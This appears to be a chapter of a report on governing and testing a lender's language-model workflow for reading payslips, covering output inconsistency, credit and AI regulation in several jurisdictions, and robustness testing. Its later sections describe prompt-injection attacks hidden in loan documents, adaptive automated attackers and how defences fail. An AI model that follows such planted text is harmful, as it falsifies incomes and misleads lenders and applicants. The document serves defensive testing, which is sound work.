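Output inconsistency means that the same model gives different answers to the same input. It is not a form of distribution shift, because it happens when the applicants, the economy and the model version stay the same. One cause is deliberate, as models normally choose each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, which should make its answers repeatable.

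In practice, a model's answers to identical requests can still vary at temperature zero. A supplier processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

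Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three financial tasks, with 16 runs for each combination of model, task and temperature. The table shows how often the outputs were identical at temperature zero.

| Model | Questions about annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
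| Mistral-Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The 12.5% comes from only 2 of 16 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 36.0%. The perfect scores are also uncertain. Sixteen identical runs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 80.6%, so a model in the top rows might still differ in almost one run in five.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models suit regulated work and that GPT-OSS-120B does not, whatever its settings. Five models from five developers are too few to show that size causes the difference. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same on all three tasks, so the cause could be the way the service ran it. Khatchadourian and Franco also work for IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that commonly used small models were rarely close to consistent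 over ten repetitions of the same questions. Individual answers changed between repetitions but overall accuracy hardly did, so a lender that tracks only average accuracy would not notice the inconsistency.

The scoring was also stricter than the lender needs, because a single changed character counted as a difference. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a difference matters only if it affects the process. It is harmless for two summaries to word the same facts differently, but not for two runs to read different incomes from the same payslip. Khatchadourian and Franco's separate check on facts allows numbers to differ by 5%, which is too loose for a loan decision. An applicant with monthly debts of $1,700 and a monthly income of $4,800 has a debt-to-income ratio of 35.4% and is approved. If the income is read as 5% lower, the ratio rises to 37.3% and the case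 goes to staff.

Inconsistency can lead the lender to treat two identical applicants differently, and it lets applicants improve their chances by reapplying. Suppose an ambiguous payslip has a 10% chance of a favourable misreading each time the model processes it. If the runs are independent, an applicant who applies five times has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of at least one favourable misreading. The lender can prevent this for identical files by storing and reusing the first extraction, but a new photograph of the same payslip is a different file, so the model would process it again.

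## What do financial supervisors require?

If the lender wrongly declines an applicant, whether it broke the law depends mostly on how it treated the applicant, and little on whether the error came from a hostile sentence, a new payslip layout or a random misreading. Statutes and regulations are binding, and a firm that breaks them can face fines, lawsuits or orders to change. Guidance describes what a supervisor regards as good practice. Departing from it is not an offence in itself, but a supervisor can still act against a firm that it finds badly run. In the United States, nearly everything written specifically about language models in banking is guidance. The binding rules are decades old and apply whether a clerk or a model reads the payslip.

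### The US duty to explain a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, bind every US creditor, including lenders that are not banks. They forbid discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, and they require lenders to tell applicants their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that declines an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot merely state that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

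If the engine declines an applicant for high debt relative to income, but the model that drafts the letter gives the reason as "short employment history", the lender has broken the rule even if the refusal was correct.

A specific reason can still hide an error. Regulation B's sample form lists "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason, with no figures. The applicant whose two-weekly pay the model recorded as monthly would not learn from this reason that the lender had used a monthly income of $2,215. The lender does not have to state the income it used, but stating it would let the applicant spot the mistake.

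The 30-day limit also restricts how long the lender can manage without the model. If staff take over completely, they can decide only 200 of the 1,000 applications that arrive each day. Working in order of arrival, they would reach the applications from the fifth day about 20 working days (four weeks) later. Those from the sixth day would wait about 24 working days and miss the deadline. If an application lacks information, the lender may instead send a notice that lists what is missing and allows a reasonable time to supply it, but this would not cover delays caused by the loss of the lender's own software.

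Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application and the information it used for 25 months after notifying a consumer.

### The April 2026 guidance on model risk

Model risk management is how banks validate, monitor and govern the models they rely on. US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve published the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

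The agencies describe three parts of validation: assessing whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as products, clients and markets change. The people who challenge a model should have the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. Banks should apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code and data. They should also consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data, a common cause that could defeat the lender's checks.

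The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserve the power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their own risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

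If the lender were a large bank, the guidance might not cover any part of its workflow. The footnote excludes the language model. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as converting two-weekly pay into monthly income, and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories. An engine that only applies the 36% and 45% limits would probably be excluded too. If the engine used a statistical score, the guidance would cover that score, and a validator would have to review the quality of its inputs. This would indirectly bring the language model under review, because the inputs include the incomes it extracted.

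### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance covers other kinds. It prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

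The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank would be unwise to ignore it. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework gives insight into what examiners may consider.

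Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. Relevant factors include the effect on customers, how easily the bank can reverse a decision, and how much the system does without human involvement. On this basis, the lender's extraction model deserves strict controls, because most of the incomes it extracts go unchecked. The table applies five components, as Morrison Foerster summarises them, to the lender.

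| Component | What a bank may do | What this could mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Document the system's purpose, data access and actions, and when to suspend it | The model may fill in fields for one application, and a named person can switch it off |
| Human control | Have people approve outputs, or monitor with a practical ability to intervene | Staff approve the 80 referred cases, and somebody monitors the other 920 |
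| Monitoring | Track average performance and rare events that cause serious harm | Measure errors by type of payslip as well as overall |
| Testing | Match the rigour, frequency and independence of tests to the importance of the use | Test extraction harder than the drafting of letters |
| Resilience | For higher-risk uses, document and test suspension, continuity and recovery, including fallback processes | Rehearse a day without the model |

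Examiners were asking about these matters before the framework existed. Tolomia reports that by July 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking detailed questions in routine examinations about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches (means of shutting a system down). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), relying on unnamed sources, report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that US regulators have also asked whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they use Chinese-developed technology.

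### The dispute over the exclusion

Critics of the April guidance object that banks now have to guess what examiners want. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay in American Banker, accepts that the 2011 guidance suited language models badly and slowed careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. A bank must devise its own standard for testing, monitoring and independent challenge, and may find out only during an examination that the standard is too low. The bank would also bear much of the cost of a failure, since suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees and insurers can now exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

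The reports of routine questioning support the essay's main complaint. One of its legal arguments, that the 2011 guidance carried full supervisory force, is weaker. That argument relies on a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The finding settled whether the agencies had to submit the guidance to Congress, but it did not make the guidance binding on banks, because the act also covers many non-binding statements.

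The agencies briefly defend their approach by saying that the technology is new and changes quickly. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion essay, published in American Banker, develops this defence. It argues that fully validating a generative AI model before deployment is nearly impossible, because suppliers update their models continuously and staff use them for tasks the developers never foresaw. A bank that insisted on full validation would also be slow to adopt AI for defence while attackers used AI freely. But the bank's other legal duties still apply, and it is still generally expected to manage its risks.

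This argument is convincing for a general assistant that thousands of employees use in different ways, but much less so for a model that extracts income from payslips. The lender can keep the version fixed, run it on stored documents with known incomes, and repeat the test after each change. The agencies also did not need to write fixed rules for generative AI, because the April text contains none for any model. It asks banks to adapt broad principles to their own circumstances, and independent challenge and monitoring will still apply when a supplier releases a new version.

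The agencies have one good reason for caution, which is that anything they write now about language models could outlast the models it describes. Banks treated the 2011 text as the standard for 15 years, although it was only guidance. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby, welcomed the April text as making room for responsible innovation.

The OCC has since moved towards the critics' position. According to Morrison Foerster, its November framework says some model risk principles may be instructive for generative AI if examiners allow for its variable answers and frequent updates. Banks can now see what OCC examiners may ask about, but they still have no equivalent text addressed to them, and the framework does not set out the views of the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In April the agencies also announced plans for a request for information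 on generative and agentic AI, which would let banks comment before any further guidance.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to lending. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is among them.

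The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A firm that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

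Under the new regulation, the duties apply to systems that private firms put into service before 2 December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. This gives firms an incentive to deploy early and then change little. It is unclear whether replacing a supplier's language model counts as a significant change in design.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the requirements most relevant to robustness (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). A high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions for use must state its accuracy. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Firms may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this resilience, but the act does not require them to.

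The system must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, which would include a payslip written to manipulate the model, though it does not mention prompt injection. The article requires measures appropriate to the risk.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the firm that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit workflow on a supplier's language model can therefore be the provider of that workflow.

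### Is payslip extraction high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treated such systems as high-risk whatever else they do.

If the lender were European, it could argue that its extraction model does not evaluate anyone. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. One example in the act's preamble is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what the extraction model does. The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their economic situation, and the case summary comes closer to this than the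 extraction does.

The Commission's draft interprets these exemptions narrowly. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that adding a human reviewer does not by itself make a system low-risk. A supervisor might also treat extraction and decision as one system, since the extracted income directly affects the outcome. But if the decision engine applies only rules written by people, it may not count as AI under the act. The lender could then claim that extraction is merely preparatory and that the engine is not AI, although together they decide who gets a loan.

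The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive separately gives consumers the right to ask for an explanation, express a view and request a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

### Suppliers and exit plans under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025, whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial firms, though not every non-bank lender. Covered firms must manage their technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. These rules apply to a language model that a bank uses through a supplier's online service.

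The requirements are stricter when a service supports a critical or important function, as payslip extraction probably would at a bank that lends mainly to consumers. The contract must give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier and provide for a transition period if the service ends. The bank needs a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or breaking other rules. It must also consider whether it depends too heavily on a supplier it could not easily replace.

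A supplier may give only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a bank would struggle to defend an exit plan that names a second model but includes no test of it on the bank's own payslips. A second model from the same supplier would not help if the supplier failed.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has no general AI statute and relies mostly on existing rules. Under data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a firm that makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which is also binding, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The main text on models is supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024 and sets expectations for banks that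 have permission to calculate capital with their own models. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that the US guidance excludes. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England has more recently pressed banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI.

In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues binding notices on technology risk. A bank must be able to restore a critical system within four hours of a disruption and keep that system's unplanned downtime to four hours in any 12 months. Whether these limits apply to a loan workflow depends on how seriously its failure would disrupt the bank or its customers. MAS's texts on AI itself are guidance. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Unlike the US agencies' April guidance, the draft expressly includes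 generative AI and agents, and it keeps its principles broad to handle rapid change. Firms would list their uses of AI, rate each by impact, complexity and how far they rely on it, and match their controls to the rating. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period.

### What a firm must be able to show

The table covers a consumer loan decision that relies on a language model. The middle column lists binding duties, and the right column lists what a supervisor may ask for under guidance or in an examination.

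| Jurisdiction | Required by law | Expected or likely to be asked |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Notice within 30 days, the specific and actual reasons for a refusal, no unlawful discrimination, records for 25 months | For national banks, evidence of testing, monitoring, a way to suspend the model, and a fallback |
| European Union | For firms under DORA, a supplier register, and a tested exit plan for important functions. For high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15 | Reasons for treating any part of the workflow as exempt from the high-risk duties |
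| United Kingdom | Information, human intervention and a way to contest wholly automated decisions; action to deliver good outcomes for customers | For banks under SS1/23, validation and monitoring that can extend to language models |
| Singapore | For banks, recovery of critical systems within four hours | Under the 2025 draft, a list of AI uses, a risk rating for each, and controls to match |

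## How should such a system be tested and monitored?

OCC examiners may ask a bank for evidence of testing and monitoring, but their framework lets the bank choose the tests. For the lender, testing begins before launch, on a few thousand stored applications whose incomes and debts staff have confirmed. Published tests of the language model are a poor substitute because they don't cover the lender's documents, decision engine or income checks.

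### Counting changed decisions

In an injection test, testers run two copies of the same application through the whole workflow, from extraction to the draft letter, on a test version of the database. One copy is the original, and the other has hostile text added to a payslip or bank statement. The attack succeeds if the altered copy produces the record or decision the testers were aiming for, such as a higher income or an approval instead of a refusal.

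Testers should count changed records and changed decisions separately. If the hostile text changes the income in 30 of 500 pairs, and the comparison with payroll records sends 27 of those to staff, the model has failed in 6% of the tests and the automatic workflow in 0.6%. The 6% still matters because it shows how heavily the lender depends on that one check.

Searching the output for suspicious wording is less reliable than checking the agent's actions, because it can count a model's warning about an attack as a successful attack and miss a false number. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on a simulated agent as successful only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended values. The attackers' goals are harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the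 agent is booking a tutor, so a model cannot pass merely by recognising that an action is dangerous. This kind of test suits the lender because a false income also looks harmless.

The unaltered copy shows how the system behaves without an attack. In *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes it reviewed, both with no attack and with the simplest attack. The attack had no measurable effect, but the result under attack alone would suggest that it worked more than a quarter of the time.

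### Testers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks is easy to rerun after every change, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a system can resist adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences with the best results against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones, though only on a small model. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

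Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an automated tester from 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent can try 20 injections, for a total of 320 across all agents. The agents see how close each attempt came to succeeding, read a leaderboard of the best attempts and leave notes for their teammates. The table shows how many of 100 scenarios the tester succeeded in when different models ran its agents.

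| Model running the attack | Attempts allowed | Broken on Gemini 3.8 Flash | Broken on Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90 | 34 |

A bank that had tested Gemini 4 Argon with any of the three weaker attackers would have seen a perfect score. Google ran these tests with the defences outside the model switched off, so the commercial service may do better.

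Memory also helped the attacker. When Gemini 4 Argon started with no prepared strategies and could not save any, it broke 65 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When it could save each successful method for later scenarios, it broke 95. A real fraudster with several applications to submit can learn the same way.

The lender's testers should attack the system with the strongest model they can get, record which attacks work, and check after each attempt whether the decision changed. They should also know how the defences work, as Narisetty and colleagues specify in their protocol for adaptive tests. Testers need many attempts, because when Deep and colleagues let their attacker revise its methods over hundreds of rounds, every defence that relied on the model being attacked eventually failed.

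Developers should not then tune the system until it beats this one tester. Nasr and colleagues consider surviving an automated attack necessary but not sufficient. They found that defences that stopped nearly all attacks in public tests were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

### Honest applications

A defence can stop prompt injections but make the system less useful. Wang and colleagues found that many published defences look effective because they suppress text that the agent needs for its task. To guard against this, Narisetty and colleagues' protocol records successful attacks along with how much useful work the system still completes compared with an undefended one, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much computation the defence adds.

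For the lender, these are the share of honest applications with correct fields, the share sent to staff, and the cost per application. The honest files should include some with text that resembles instructions, such as an employer's printed correction to last month's pay or a payment reference with a request to disregard an earlier transfer. A filter tested only on tidy payslips may block such files after launch.

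### Files as long as real ones

Two payslips and three months of bank statements can fill many pages, but most injection tests use inputs of no more than a few hundred tokens. LongPIBench uses documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens in four tasks, which are reviewing research papers, screening résumés, reviewing code and summarising email. The table shows attack success rates on LongPIBench and two older test sets. SecInfer uses extra computation for each answer, PromptLocate finds and removes the injected passage, and MetaSecAlign 8B is a model trained to resist injection.

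| Defence | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LongPIBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 61% | 98% |
| SecInfer | 0% | 1% | 91% |
| PromptLocate | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 1% | 78% |

Length probably explains only part of this gap, because the tasks differ and the attacks may too. Liu and colleagues state that every test set faced the same older attack, but the LongPIBench figures equal the averages they report elsewhere for a stronger one, in which the injected text claims to come from someone in authority. In a controlled test, they found that adding harmless text changed the results, but they could not explain why.

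Filters did badly on the long documents as well. DataSentinel flagged between 54% and 100% of the clean documents, depending on the task. PIShield flagged none of them but missed between 13% and 85% of the attacks. The attack's position also affected its success rate, which in code review rose from 53% at the start of the file to 87% at the end.

In LongPIBench, GPT-5.6, a fairly recent model, produced the attacker's result for 61% of attacked documents and 8% of clean ones. The 61% is far above the 3.1% of attempts that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's comparison, where the attacker wanted a plainly harmful action. The attacker in LongPIBench usually wants a favourable judgement, such as a high rating or a place on a shortlist, which is closer to what a dishonest loan applicant wants.

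LongPIBench contains no financial documents, and it has only 100 documents per task, so each percentage can be off by almost ten points. The lender should use the benchmark's method to build its own test set from complete loan files, with hostile text on the first page, in the middle and at the end.

### Later periods, new layouts and a recession

The lender should develop the workflow on applications up to some date and test it on later ones. A random split of old applications puts the same months and payroll companies in both the development and test sets, so it cannot show how well the system handles change. Development includes wording the prompt, so if engineers adjusted the prompt until the model read the 2025 payslips correctly, those payslips can no longer serve as a test.

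Rahman and Tabassum followed this principle, using each year's results only to update the model for later years. But their test still gave the model too much information, because a three-year loan from 2011 can default in 2013, and a lender updating its model for 2012 could not have known about that default.

To test the system on new layouts, testers can choose, say, ten payroll companies and withhold all their payslips from the developers. They should report the error rate for each company separately. They can also alter familiar payslips by moving the pay period to a second page or blurring the scan.

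The effects of a recession are harder to test because the lender may have no records from one. It can at least recalculate past applications under worse assumptions. If every income falls by 10% and debts stay the same, applicants with debt ratios between 32.4% and 36% move from approval to referral, and those between 40.5% and 45% move from referral to refusal. The first group is probably larger, so staff would have more cases to review just as more borrowers got into difficulty. The lender can also double everyone's odds of default, which turns a 10% risk into about 18%, and check whether its current prices would still cover the losses.

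The lender can also use the stored files to measure output inconsistency. It might run 500 of them five times each and count the files whose income or outcome changes between runs. Because the supplier's other traffic can affect the answers, it should do the runs at different times of day and with several requests at once. Khatchadourian and Franco varied the load in this way. They also found that raising the temperature from zero to 0.2 cut the share of identical answers to questions about annual reports to between 25% and 75%, so the test must use the live system's settings.

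### What a clean result proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and testers make *n* independent attempts. The chance that they see no success is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that a clean result leaves plausible, the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The table applies the formula to the lender's assumed 1,250 injection attempts a year.

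| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Successes a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 37 |
| 129 | 2.3% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The second row is Anthropic's browser test, in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 with safeguards succeeded in 129 scenarios. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, but using 1,290 as *n* would be wrong because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The problem is worse in Deep and colleagues' test, where each round reworked the best attempts of the last. Their check in ordinary code blocked all 15,000 attacks, for which the formula gives 0.02%, but that figure assumes 15,000 independent trials and there were far fewer.

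The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Each of the three weaker attackers failed in all 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, which gives an upper limit of 3% on its success rate. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 of the same scenarios, and in 34 with more attempts.

The formula also works for false alarms, and independence is easier to arrange here because honest applicants do not coordinate. A filter that flags none of 100 honest files in a test might still flag 3% of them in use, or about 30 applicants a day. In the earlier example, half of all flagged files would be attacks if the false-alarm rate were about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below that level, the lender needs to run the filter on 1,000 honest files, or one day's applications, without flagging any.

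### Weighting errors by their cost

An error rate counts a misspelt employer name and a bad loan equally. The lender can instead weight each kind of error by its cost. The table compares two hypothetical versions of the workflow on the same 1,000 files.

| Error | Assumed cost of each | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong employer name | $5 | 30 | 5 |
| Good applicant sent to staff needlessly | $40 | 10 | 5 |
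| Good applicant declined | $600 | 2 | 4 |
| Bad loan approved | $6,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Total errors | | 43 | 20 |
| Total cost | | $7,750 | $38,625 |

Version B makes fewer than half as many errors but costs five times as much. Likewise, one attack that changes a loan decision matters more than several that alter a spelling.

This total depends heavily on the rarest errors. If both versions were equally likely to approve a bad loan, seven such errors would still split six to one or worse about one time in eight. The lender should therefore test many more files near the 36% and 45% limits, where a small error changes the outcome, and reweight the results to match the normal mix of applications.

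A refusal costs the lender little profit but may leave the applicant without a car or a home repair, so a lender that counts only its own losses will accept too many wrongful refusals. Lenders should set separate limits for unlawful discrimination and false reasons in refusal letters, rather than include them in the total cost of errors, because savings on bad loans cannot make up for them.

### Checking that the controls exist

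*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) audits 15 published designs for language-model agents that trade in financial markets. It rates each design on four kinds of robustness: foreseeing a crash, reacting quickly, limiting losses and recovering. It also gives five security ratings, covering false news, injected instructions, misuse of tools, tampering with memory, and harm that a hijacked agent does to others.

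Of the 60 robustness ratings, 39 were "no credit" and none were "full credit". Nine of the 75 security ratings were "full credit", each time because the design left out the component an attacker would target, such as long-term memory. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. The ratings cover only what the papers describe, so "no credit" does not prove that a running system lacks the control.

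Seven of the designs came with code, which Wang and Saxena rated separately from the papers. The code and the paper received the same rating in 39 of 63 cases. The code scored better in 21, often because it was a prototype that could not place orders. It scored worse in three, all for QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and an automatic limit on losses, neither of which is in the released code. None of the seven programs enforced a loss limit outside the model. The ratings involve judgement, and a language model that rated the papers independently disagreed with the two human experts 53% of the time.

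The systems are research prototypes, so their scores are weak evidence about banks. But the differences between the papers and their code are a good reason for the lender to test each control in its own design documents by triggering it. Testers can submit a payslip that contradicts the payroll record and confirm that the case reaches staff, or have the letter model try to send an email and confirm that the software blocks it.

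Wang and Saxena also showed that a famous test case can give misleading results. They gave three models a share position and the false report of an attack on the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of trials when the message named Barack Obama and in 96% when it said "the President" instead. When the name was included and the model did not sell, most of its answers mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax, so it was apparently drawing on training data about the event. Test files that copy well-known frauds could likewise make the lender's model look more robust than it is.

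Their simulated market suggests that testing one case at a time can miss the effect of many errors happening together. A false headline lowered the price by 0.1% when there were no agents, but caused a crash in every run with 400 agents because they all sold within about four minutes. A lender's errors can also happen together, for example when a payroll company changes its payslip layout and the model misreads all of that company's payslips from then on.

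### The population stability index

After launch, the lender has to notice changes that its tests did not anticipate. Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI, which measures how far the current mix of applicants has moved from the mix on which developers built the model. An analyst sorts applicants into bins, for example by income, and calculates

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*),

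where *e* is the expected share in a bin, *a* is the actual share, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose the lender chose four income bands that each held a quarter of applicants at launch.

| Income band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
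| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

The usual rule is that a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. With a PSI of about 0.23, the lender should investigate. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave them in an example and did not derive them from any stated size of shift or from sampling error.

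The thresholds do not depend on the number of cases, *n*. If nothing has changed, *n* × PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *B* is the number of bins, so the average PSI is about (*B* − 1)/*n*. For the 80 cases that staff review each day, sorted into ten bins, this is 9/80, or about 0.11. The index would therefore trigger an investigation on more than half of the days when nothing has changed. For all 1,000 applications, the average is 0.009.

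In Potgieter and colleagues' simulations with 50 cases and ten bins, the PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of trials even though the distribution had not changed. With 500 cases and a real, moderate shift, it almost never exceeded 0.25. They count the second result as a failure too, which is a little harsh. The true PSI was 0.10, and at that level the rule recommends investigation rather than a rebuild.

Their alternative replaces the logarithm with (*a* − *e*)²/*e* and adjusts the thresholds for the number of cases and bins. Users first choose how large a shift in any one bin they can tolerate, but the recommended formula lowers that tolerance as the number of cases grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins, a shift of about 0.3 percentage points per bin is enough to trigger the most serious warning. A lender would do better to base the tolerance on how large a shift would change its losses.

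Changing the threshold does not help the PSI distinguish a change in customers from a change in measurement, a limitation of such measures that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. If the model starts recording two weeks' pay as a month's, the PSI rises just as it would if poorer people had applied. It may also barely rise. If the misreading moves 1% of applicants from the upper three income bands to the lowest, the PSI is about 0.0005, even though the error affects ten people a day.

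The index also doesn't measure outcomes, so it would stay near zero during a concept shift such as the one among tenants whose rents have risen. The average predicted risk can be equally uninformative because two shifts in opposite directions may cancel out, as du Pisanie and colleagues note.

### Signals that arrive before the defaults

Repayment is the most direct check on a lending decision, but it takes too long to observe. Banks commonly define default as three missed payments within 12 months, so the results for January's loans are complete only the following January. The number of defaults also varies by chance. If 100 borrowers each have a 5% risk of default, the lender expects five defaults, but anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. The lender therefore needs earlier signals, and its fallback design should state what happens when each one triggers an alarm.

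A rerun set is a fixed collection of applications with known answers that the lender runs through the live workflow every day. Since the files never change, any change in the results beyond the normal variation between runs must come from the system. With 200 files, the lender has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of catching a fault that affects 1% of documents at random. A fault in reading one company's payslips will show up only if the set includes payslips from that company, so the set needs several examples of every common layout.

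Such faults do occur on the supplier's side. Khatchadourian and Franco cite one that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which a software error made Claude produce random anomalies, but only when the service processed requests in batches of certain sizes. An overnight rerun, when traffic is low, could miss such a fault, so the lender should spread the files over the working day. The rerun set contains no new customers or layouts, so rerunning it doesn't test how the system handles them.

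For current applicants, the best early signal of extraction errors is the share of applications where the extracted income does not match independent income data. The lender already makes this comparison to protect individual decisions, and it can track the share daily. Analysts should break it down by payroll company. If 4% of all applications usually show a mismatch and one company's share jumps to 60%, that company has probably changed its payslips. This measure leaves out applicants with no payroll record or bank feed, who may well have the most unusual documents.

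The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which staff correct the model's figures. Tracking it requires no extra reviews, but it covers only the 80 or so referred cases. A low rate can also mean either that the model is accurate or that reviewers have stopped checking. The lender can widen the coverage by having staff check a random 40 of the other 920 applications each day against the original documents. This would use a third of their spare capacity, which the income checks also need.

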